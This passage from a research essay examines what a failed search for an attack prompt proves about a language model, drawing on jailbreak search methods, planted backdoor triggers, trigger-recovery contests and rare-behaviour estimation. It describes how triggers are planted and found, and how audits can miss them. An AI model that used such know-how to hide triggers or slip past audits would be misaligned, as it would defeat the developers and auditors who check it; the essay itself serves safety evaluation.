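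This is a good counterexample to the assumption that a model vulnerable to steering must also be vulnerable to a given text attack. It doesn't show that no text input can produce the steered behaviour. Zero successes in 572 attempts suggest that this attack would work on less than about 0.5% of similar requests, but this bound doesn't apply to other attacks.

There is direct evidence that other text works. Dékány and colleagues probably tested the same released latent-trained model, and for 16 of 40 requests, at least one of their attempts succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues also found working prompts by hand for the Llama-3 models they had trained. Even fixing the opening of the reply, which resembles the simple attack used by Mishra and colleagues, succeeded in 6.8% of Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, according to their grader.

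The 91% is uncertain for a different reason. Mishra and colleagues looked only for refusal phrases, a test that greatly overstated success in the experiment by Cakar and colleagues. Many of the hardened model's steered replies may well have been harmful, but we can't determine how many from the phrase test. The test can also understate success by rejecting a harmful reply that contains an apology or a warning.

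A stricter comparison would judge the content of the replies, use several strong text attacks and apply them to the same requests as the steering. It could then report the number of requests for which both steering and text attacks succeeded, only one did or neither did, which two separate averages can't show.

The number of internal failures can correlate perfectly with the number of text failures across models, even if no text can reproduce most of the internal ones. Suppose three models have 100, 50 and 10 internal failures, and text can reproduce 10, 5 and 1 of them. The correlation is 1, and training that halves the internal failures might well halve the text failures too, but text still can't reproduce 90% of the internal failures in each model. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that internal and text attacks often exploit the same weaknesses, but it can't show whether a user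 could trigger a particular internal failure.

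## What a failed search for a prompt establishes

To learn whether a user could trigger a particular internal failure, a researcher has to look for a text that does it. If the search finds nothing, either no such text exists or the search missed it. Anyone who treats the failed search as good news relies on an argument like this one:

1. If a text counterpart existed, this search would probably have found it.
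2. The search found none.
3. So there is probably no text counterpart.

The second line is a record of what happened, but the first is an assumption about how good the search is, and the argument depends mostly on that assumption. Researchers can't test it on the case in question without already knowing whether a working text exists. They can, however, run the same search on other cases where one is known to exist. The share of those cases in which the search finds a working text is its recovery rate.

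### Tests on prompts already known to work

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two search methods to try to make chat models write abusive words. ARCA swaps tokens one at a time, and GBDA uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Neither method succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, which was trained against such language. The researchers had to decide whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak.

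The researchers built harmless test cases with known solutions. They took short passages from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. The researchers used rare outputs like this as targets. They knew each target had a solution because one of their sequences had already produced it.

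ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. These are poor results, because the targets weren't especially hard to find. Each target appeared after about one sequence in a million, so a million random guesses would have found it about 63% of the time. For the cases with two free tokens, that rate implies about 2,500 solutions among GPT-2's 2.5 billion two-token sequences.

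Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failed attacks on Vicuna were not evidence of robustness, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. About a month later, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced GCG, a stronger search method that got past safeguards that had looked sound.

Newer methods do much better on short texts. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) gave their search method, SODA, the probabilities a model had computed after reading a random text, and had it search for that text. The table shows how often SODA recovered every token, with 1,000 texts of each length.

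| Model | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

If SODA fails to find a one-token text for the Qwen model, there almost certainly isn't one, but we learn nothing if it fails to find a ten-token text. Its success rate also depends on how much information it has about the output. With texts of up to three tokens and the smallest model, SODA recovered 99.9% of the texts from the full probabilities for a single output token, but at most 16.7% when it saw only the words of the output, even with 100 of them. Part of that drop occurs because several texts can lead to the same words, and only finding the original counted as a success.

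### Planted triggers

Researchers can also create known cases by training a model to behave unusually whenever a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Recovery rates in these tests range from zero to 100%, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers count as a recovery and what kind of trigger they plant.

Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 received models with planted triggers and the outputs those triggers produced, and tried to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers measured how closely each submitted string resembled the planted one and whether it produced the output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that resembling the planted trigger was much harder than producing the output. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the best resemblance score as about 0.17,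 compared with 0.14 for random guessing, which scores through accidental overlaps. PEZ and two other standard methods scored below random guessing.

The same search can therefore have a recovery rate near zero for the planted string and a high one for the behaviour. An argument from a failed search has to use the rate for whatever its conclusion is about, which is the behaviour if the question is whether users can produce it, or the string if the question is what an attacker planted.

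*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest in which twelve teams searched for strings planted in five Llama 2 models. Each model had a different string that switched off its refusals. On the organisers' harmfulness score, the winning team's strings had about 91% of the combined effect of the planted ones. On one model, the winners' string worked better than the planted one, though the two shared no tokens. The second-placed team found one planted string exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark.

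The two best teams also had help that an auditor wouldn't normally have. Because all five models came from the same original, the teams could compare embeddings across the models and see which tokens the planting had disturbed. An auditor with a single suspicious model should expect a lower rate.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested a scanner that needs no such comparison and no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a trigger, so the scanner samples text from the model, picks out recurring strings, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six that had learned to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed triggers that didn't stand out among the recurring strings or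 didn't make the list of the ten best candidates.

These are good results, but they may hold only for fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was a theme, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have set off the behaviour. The test covered only the sampling step, with simpler settings than the scanner uses, so the full scanner might do somewhat better.

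*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* applies the same two methods, CSO and ML, to several triggers, which isolates the effect of the trigger. The table sums the 2026 paper's results across four models.

| Planted trigger | Recovered by CSO | Recovered by ML |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 80 of 80 runs | 80 of 80 runs |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 212 of 240 runs | 87 of 240 runs |
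| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 65 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 runs |

A researcher who tested ML only on "seriously" would have thought it was perfect. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also found the widest gap between methods on the three-token phrase.

Whether a search fails can also depend on how many candidates the researcher tests. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), a search ranked single tokens by how likely they were to be part of the trigger. The true token was among the top five in all five models but never came first, so the recovery rate is 100% if a researcher tests the top five candidates and zero if they test only the first.

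The way a behaviour got into the model also affects how easy it is to detect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, notes that triggers which always produced the same wording were easier to detect, because the model often completed the trigger or response once it had produced the first token. In the AuditBench comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues found hidden behaviours easier to uncover when a model had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations.

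A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street in 2026 gives an idea of how hard the search can be. The firm planted triggers in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants had the complete weights and could request activations, according to one entrant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which relays the official results, reports that about 15 people found the trigger in a small warm-up model, three found the one in one of the large models, and nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two large models.

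The large model that three people solved responded to a board drawn with the letter O and full stops, a starting position for a simple mathematical simulation called the Game of Life. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another entrant reports that weeks of prompting and studying activations did not reveal this trigger. On the last day, the entrant compared the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and found that the changed parts responded strongly to tokens containing "O" and ".". The failure of the earlier methods was not evidence that there was no trigger.

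A 2025 test by Qin, Hua and colleagues comes closest to searching for the text counterpart of an internal failure. They started from a behaviour, learned steering vectors that produced it, and tried to identify the trigger from the sparse autoencoder features that made up the vectors. This worked on three toy models, including one that replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any request about fruit. On another, the person searching worked out the trigger, a mix of astrology and prophetic language, without knowing it beforehand.

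The method failed on an ordinary Llama model. The researchers learned vectors that made it answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but none of the ten most important features related to Mars, even though asking for the moons of Mars is a known prompt that works. Qin and colleagues suggest that triggers may be harder to reconstruct in realistic models, or that the method may be too weak, for example because it targets a fixed sentence that the model wouldn't have produced on its own.

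Recovery rates measured on planted triggers could overestimate or underestimate how often a search would find a prompt for a failure that nobody planted. A planted trigger is usually short and has a strong effect, which makes it easier to find. But it may be one secret string among billions, whereas countless texts produce a natural behaviour such as answering in German. A designer can also build triggers that resist any efficient search, for instance by basing them on a hard cryptographic problem. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a harmless puzzle network built to defeat gradient search.

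### How far a failure should lower the estimate

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a text counterpart exists, and let r be the recovery rate. The search can fail because a counterpart exists and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − r), or because none exists, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pr. The probability that a counterpart exists after a failed search is therefore

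p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If the probability that a suitable prompt exists starts at 0.5, a failed search lowers it to 0.41 when r is 0.3 and to 0.09 when r is 0.9. The table also gives results for other starting probabilities and for the rate that ARCA achieved on the GPT-2 tests.

| Probability before the search | After failure, r = 0.11 | After failure, r = 0.3 | After failure, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
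| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The bottom right entry shows a gap in the three-line argument. There, the search would very probably have found a counterpart if one existed, but after it fails, the chance that one exists is still almost even. The conclusion also requires that a counterpart wasn't very likely to begin with. People can simply ask a model to flatter them, so for a vector that makes it do so, p should be close to 1. If even a good search fails in that case, something is probably wrong with the search.

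Other failures barely change the estimate. Rounding tests only one sequence of tokens, so r is close to zero. Inversion looks for an exact match, which steered states almost never have, so p was already close to zero.

Repeating a search helps only if its failures are partly due to chance. Suppose r is 0.3 because each run has a 30% chance of finding any given trigger. Ten independent runs then miss it only 2.8% of the time, and if all ten fail, the probability that a trigger exists falls from 0.5 to 0.03. But r could also be 0.3 because the search always finds the same 30% of triggers and never finds the rest. In that case, the probability after ten failed runs is 0.41, the same as after one. ML's results on "seriously" and "Briefly" are examples of this second case.

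The scanner succeeded on 36 of 41 models, so its true recovery rate on similar models is probably between 74% and 95%. A failure would therefore lower a probability of 0.5 to somewhere between 0.21 and 0.05. Both ranges should be wider, because many of the 41 were versions of the same few models.

A larger uncertainty is whether the new case resembles the tested ones. If there is an even chance that the trigger is a fixed string, for which r is 0.88, and an even chance that it is a theme the scanner can't find, the average rate is 0.44 and the probability falls only to 0.36. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried two recently published detection methods on their own models and found lower recovery rates than the original papers had claimed.

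### Trying every prompt, or a random sample

A search that tries every possible text has a recovery rate of 100%, apart from errors in judging the replies. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 1.6 × 10¹⁰ two-token prompts and 2.1 × 10¹⁵ three-token prompts. At 10,000 prompts a second, testing them all would take about 19 days for two tokens and 6,600 years for three.

Exhaustive search is conclusive, but it is possible only for very short texts. Even then, the result holds only for the model and question tested. A search for a behaviour usually can't check one token at a time the way SIPIT does.

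Random sampling, unlike a search, estimates how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 prompts at random from a collection of real conversations and the model behaves well on all of them. If the failure rate were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when q is above about 0.0003. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts cause the failure.

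The bound covers only prompts drawn from the same collection, so it doesn't apply to users who write in another language or deliberately look for weaknesses. It also gives almost no evidence about whether any prompt triggers the behaviour, because a single password that does so would almost never turn up in the sample. Even a low rate can produce many failures. If users send a billion prompts, a rate just under the bound would produce almost 300,000 failures.

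Checking one reply per prompt can miss further failures, because most chat models choose their words partly at random. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, no single prompt looks dangerous, but running each one once has a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

### Estimating behaviours too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of such small chances. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model shows the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They then ask how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they find that it often follows

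−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᶜ

where C and c are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the behaviour is a harmless one, such as answering an English question in German. The level is 10⁻⁶ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it does so again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.065 for a million. The researcher has seen no German reply but can expect a million prompts to include one that produces German fairly often.

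In one set of tests on harmful requests, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly estimates the risk of each prompt and uses the results to predict the worst case among new prompts.

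These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the researchers tested the forecasts on at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had started with. The forecasts also need a trend to extrapolate. If a password triggers the behaviour and prompts without it have no effect, the probabilities measured on those prompts provide no evidence of the password.

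*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the methods had to estimate them from too few inputs to count any successes. A sample with no successes is of little use here, because it looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton ran transformers with one, two or four layers on about four billion inputs each to find the true probabilities, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

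One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that are more likely than usual to produce the token, then corrects for the bias. If it draws an input 1,000 times as often as the input would normally occur, a success on that input counts one thousandth as much. This gave the best estimates in their tests. But the method has to find inputs that produce the token, so it is at least as hard as the search and likely to fail in the same cases.

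The other approach needs no working input. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose a toy model answers in German when the two parts add up to more than 5. Three prompts have the parts (4, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), which add up to 4, 3 and 3, so all three get English answers. Recombining the parts gives nine pairs, one of which, 4 and 2, adds up to 6, so the estimated probability of a German answer is one in nine. With a real model, 65,536 activations give about four billion combinations.

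The estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently in real inputs. If no text combines a 4 with a 2, the true probability is zero, and the estimate includes a state that no text can produce. The method therefore can't establish that some text produces the state, but it can give a reason to suspect that such a text might exist when a search has found none.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion might become nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. The method needs a score that measures partial progress toward the event, and there may be no such score when the event requires a password.

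### Other explanations of a failed search

Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can miss a behaviour because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops before reaching the best solution. Errors by the judge that decides whether a reply shows the behaviour can also cause a miss, and each of these explanations needs its own control.

| Possible reason for the failure | Control |
|---|---|
| The optimiser is too weak | Run it on cases with a known solution of similar length and kind; add starting points and computing time |
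| The search has the wrong target | Check how a text that is known to work scores on the search's own measure |
| The working text is longer than the search allows | Allow more tokens, and include longer known solutions in the tests |
| The working text needs several turns | Search over whole conversations, and test on known cases of that kind |
| The judge misses the behaviour | Have people read a sample of replies, including some that certainly show it |
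| The behaviour appears only sometimes | Sample many replies to each of the best candidates |

A known solution can also show whether a search failed because the optimiser was weak or because the target was wrong. If the known text scores better than anything the search found, the optimiser missed a good solution. If the known text scores worse, the target was wrong, and more computing time may only take the search further from the known text. In the toy model of the first section, for example, a search that minimised the distance to the steered state would have missed the prompt that asks for an answer in German, however good the optimiser was.

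Limits on prompt length can account for many failures. ARCA's success rate nearly tripled when it could use ten times as many tokens. Limits on the number of conversation turns are easier to overlook. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions work by Tong and colleagues in which the trigger is several short strings spread over a conversation. A search over single messages would miss such a trigger if no single message could contain the whole pattern.

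The judge used by Carlini and colleagues counted a reply as abusive if it contained a particular word. In a few cases, Vicuna output the word followed by a statement that it was joking or that the language was inappropriate. Counting these replies as abusive inflates the success rate. If a judge instead rejected replies that do show the behaviour, a search would appear to fail when it had succeeded.

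The internal change also needs a control. If steering produces the behaviour on only half the questions, a failed search on the other half doesn't count as a failure to reproduce it, because there was no behaviour to reproduce.

### What a success leaves open

When a search finds a text that produces the behaviour, the text may work through a different mechanism from the internal change. Tests with planted triggers suggest this could be common. In one of the models trained to write insecure code, the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues found a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but didn't resemble the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the behaviour, and concludes that the trigger in such a model isn't unique.

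Some of these strings may be rough versions of the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Other strings may exploit a weakness the model had before anyone planted a trigger. Testing a string on a version of the model without the trigger can distinguish the two cases.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes this kind of check. A request for a poem about spring, written in a format meant for software tools, reliably drew an odd reply from the second large model, while the same request about autumn didn't. It looked like a trigger until the entrant tried it on the first model, which did the same thing. Certain opening lines also made the first model write less secure code. That effect was repeatable and disappeared when the entrant changed a punctuation mark,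 but it wasn't the behaviour Jane Street had planted either.

A researcher can test whether a text produces a behaviour through the same direction as a steering vector by running the model on the text and removing that direction from the activations. If the behaviour stops, the text probably depends on that direction, and if it continues, the text produces it in another way. Removing a direction can also disrupt a model in general, so the researcher should remove a random direction of the same size for comparison.

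If a developer only wants to know whether users can produce a behaviour, any text that produces it is enough, whatever route it takes inside the model. The route matters if the developer plans to fix the problem by blocking one direction inside the model, because a text that takes a different route will still work. The text may also be so unusual that nobody would type it by accident, in which case it matters for deliberate attacks but hardly affects ordinary use.

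### Reporting a failed search

A report of a failed search should identify the model and the internal change, and state how often that change produces the behaviour. It should define what would have counted as a match and say who or what judged the replies. It should describe the texts the search could have found, including their maximum length, place in the prompt and number of turns, and state how many starting points and how much computing time the search used. Above all, it should give the recovery rate of the same search, with the same limits, on cases with known solutions, and describe those cases well enough for readers to decide whether they resemble the new one. If the researchers also sampled ordinary prompts, the report should say where the prompts came from and give the resulting bound on the failure rate separately.

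Suppose a steering vector makes a model answer in rhyme on 27 of 30 questions. Researchers run ten searches for a single suffix, of up to 20 tokens in one message, that has the same effect across the questions, and find none. They also plant triggers of up to 20 tokens in 30 copies of the model, and the same ten searches find a working suffix in 24 of them. A reader who initially gave even odds that such a suffix existed, and who accepts the planted triggers as a fair comparison, could then lower the probability to about 0.17. The reader would have no reason to change their estimate for longer texts or whole conversations.
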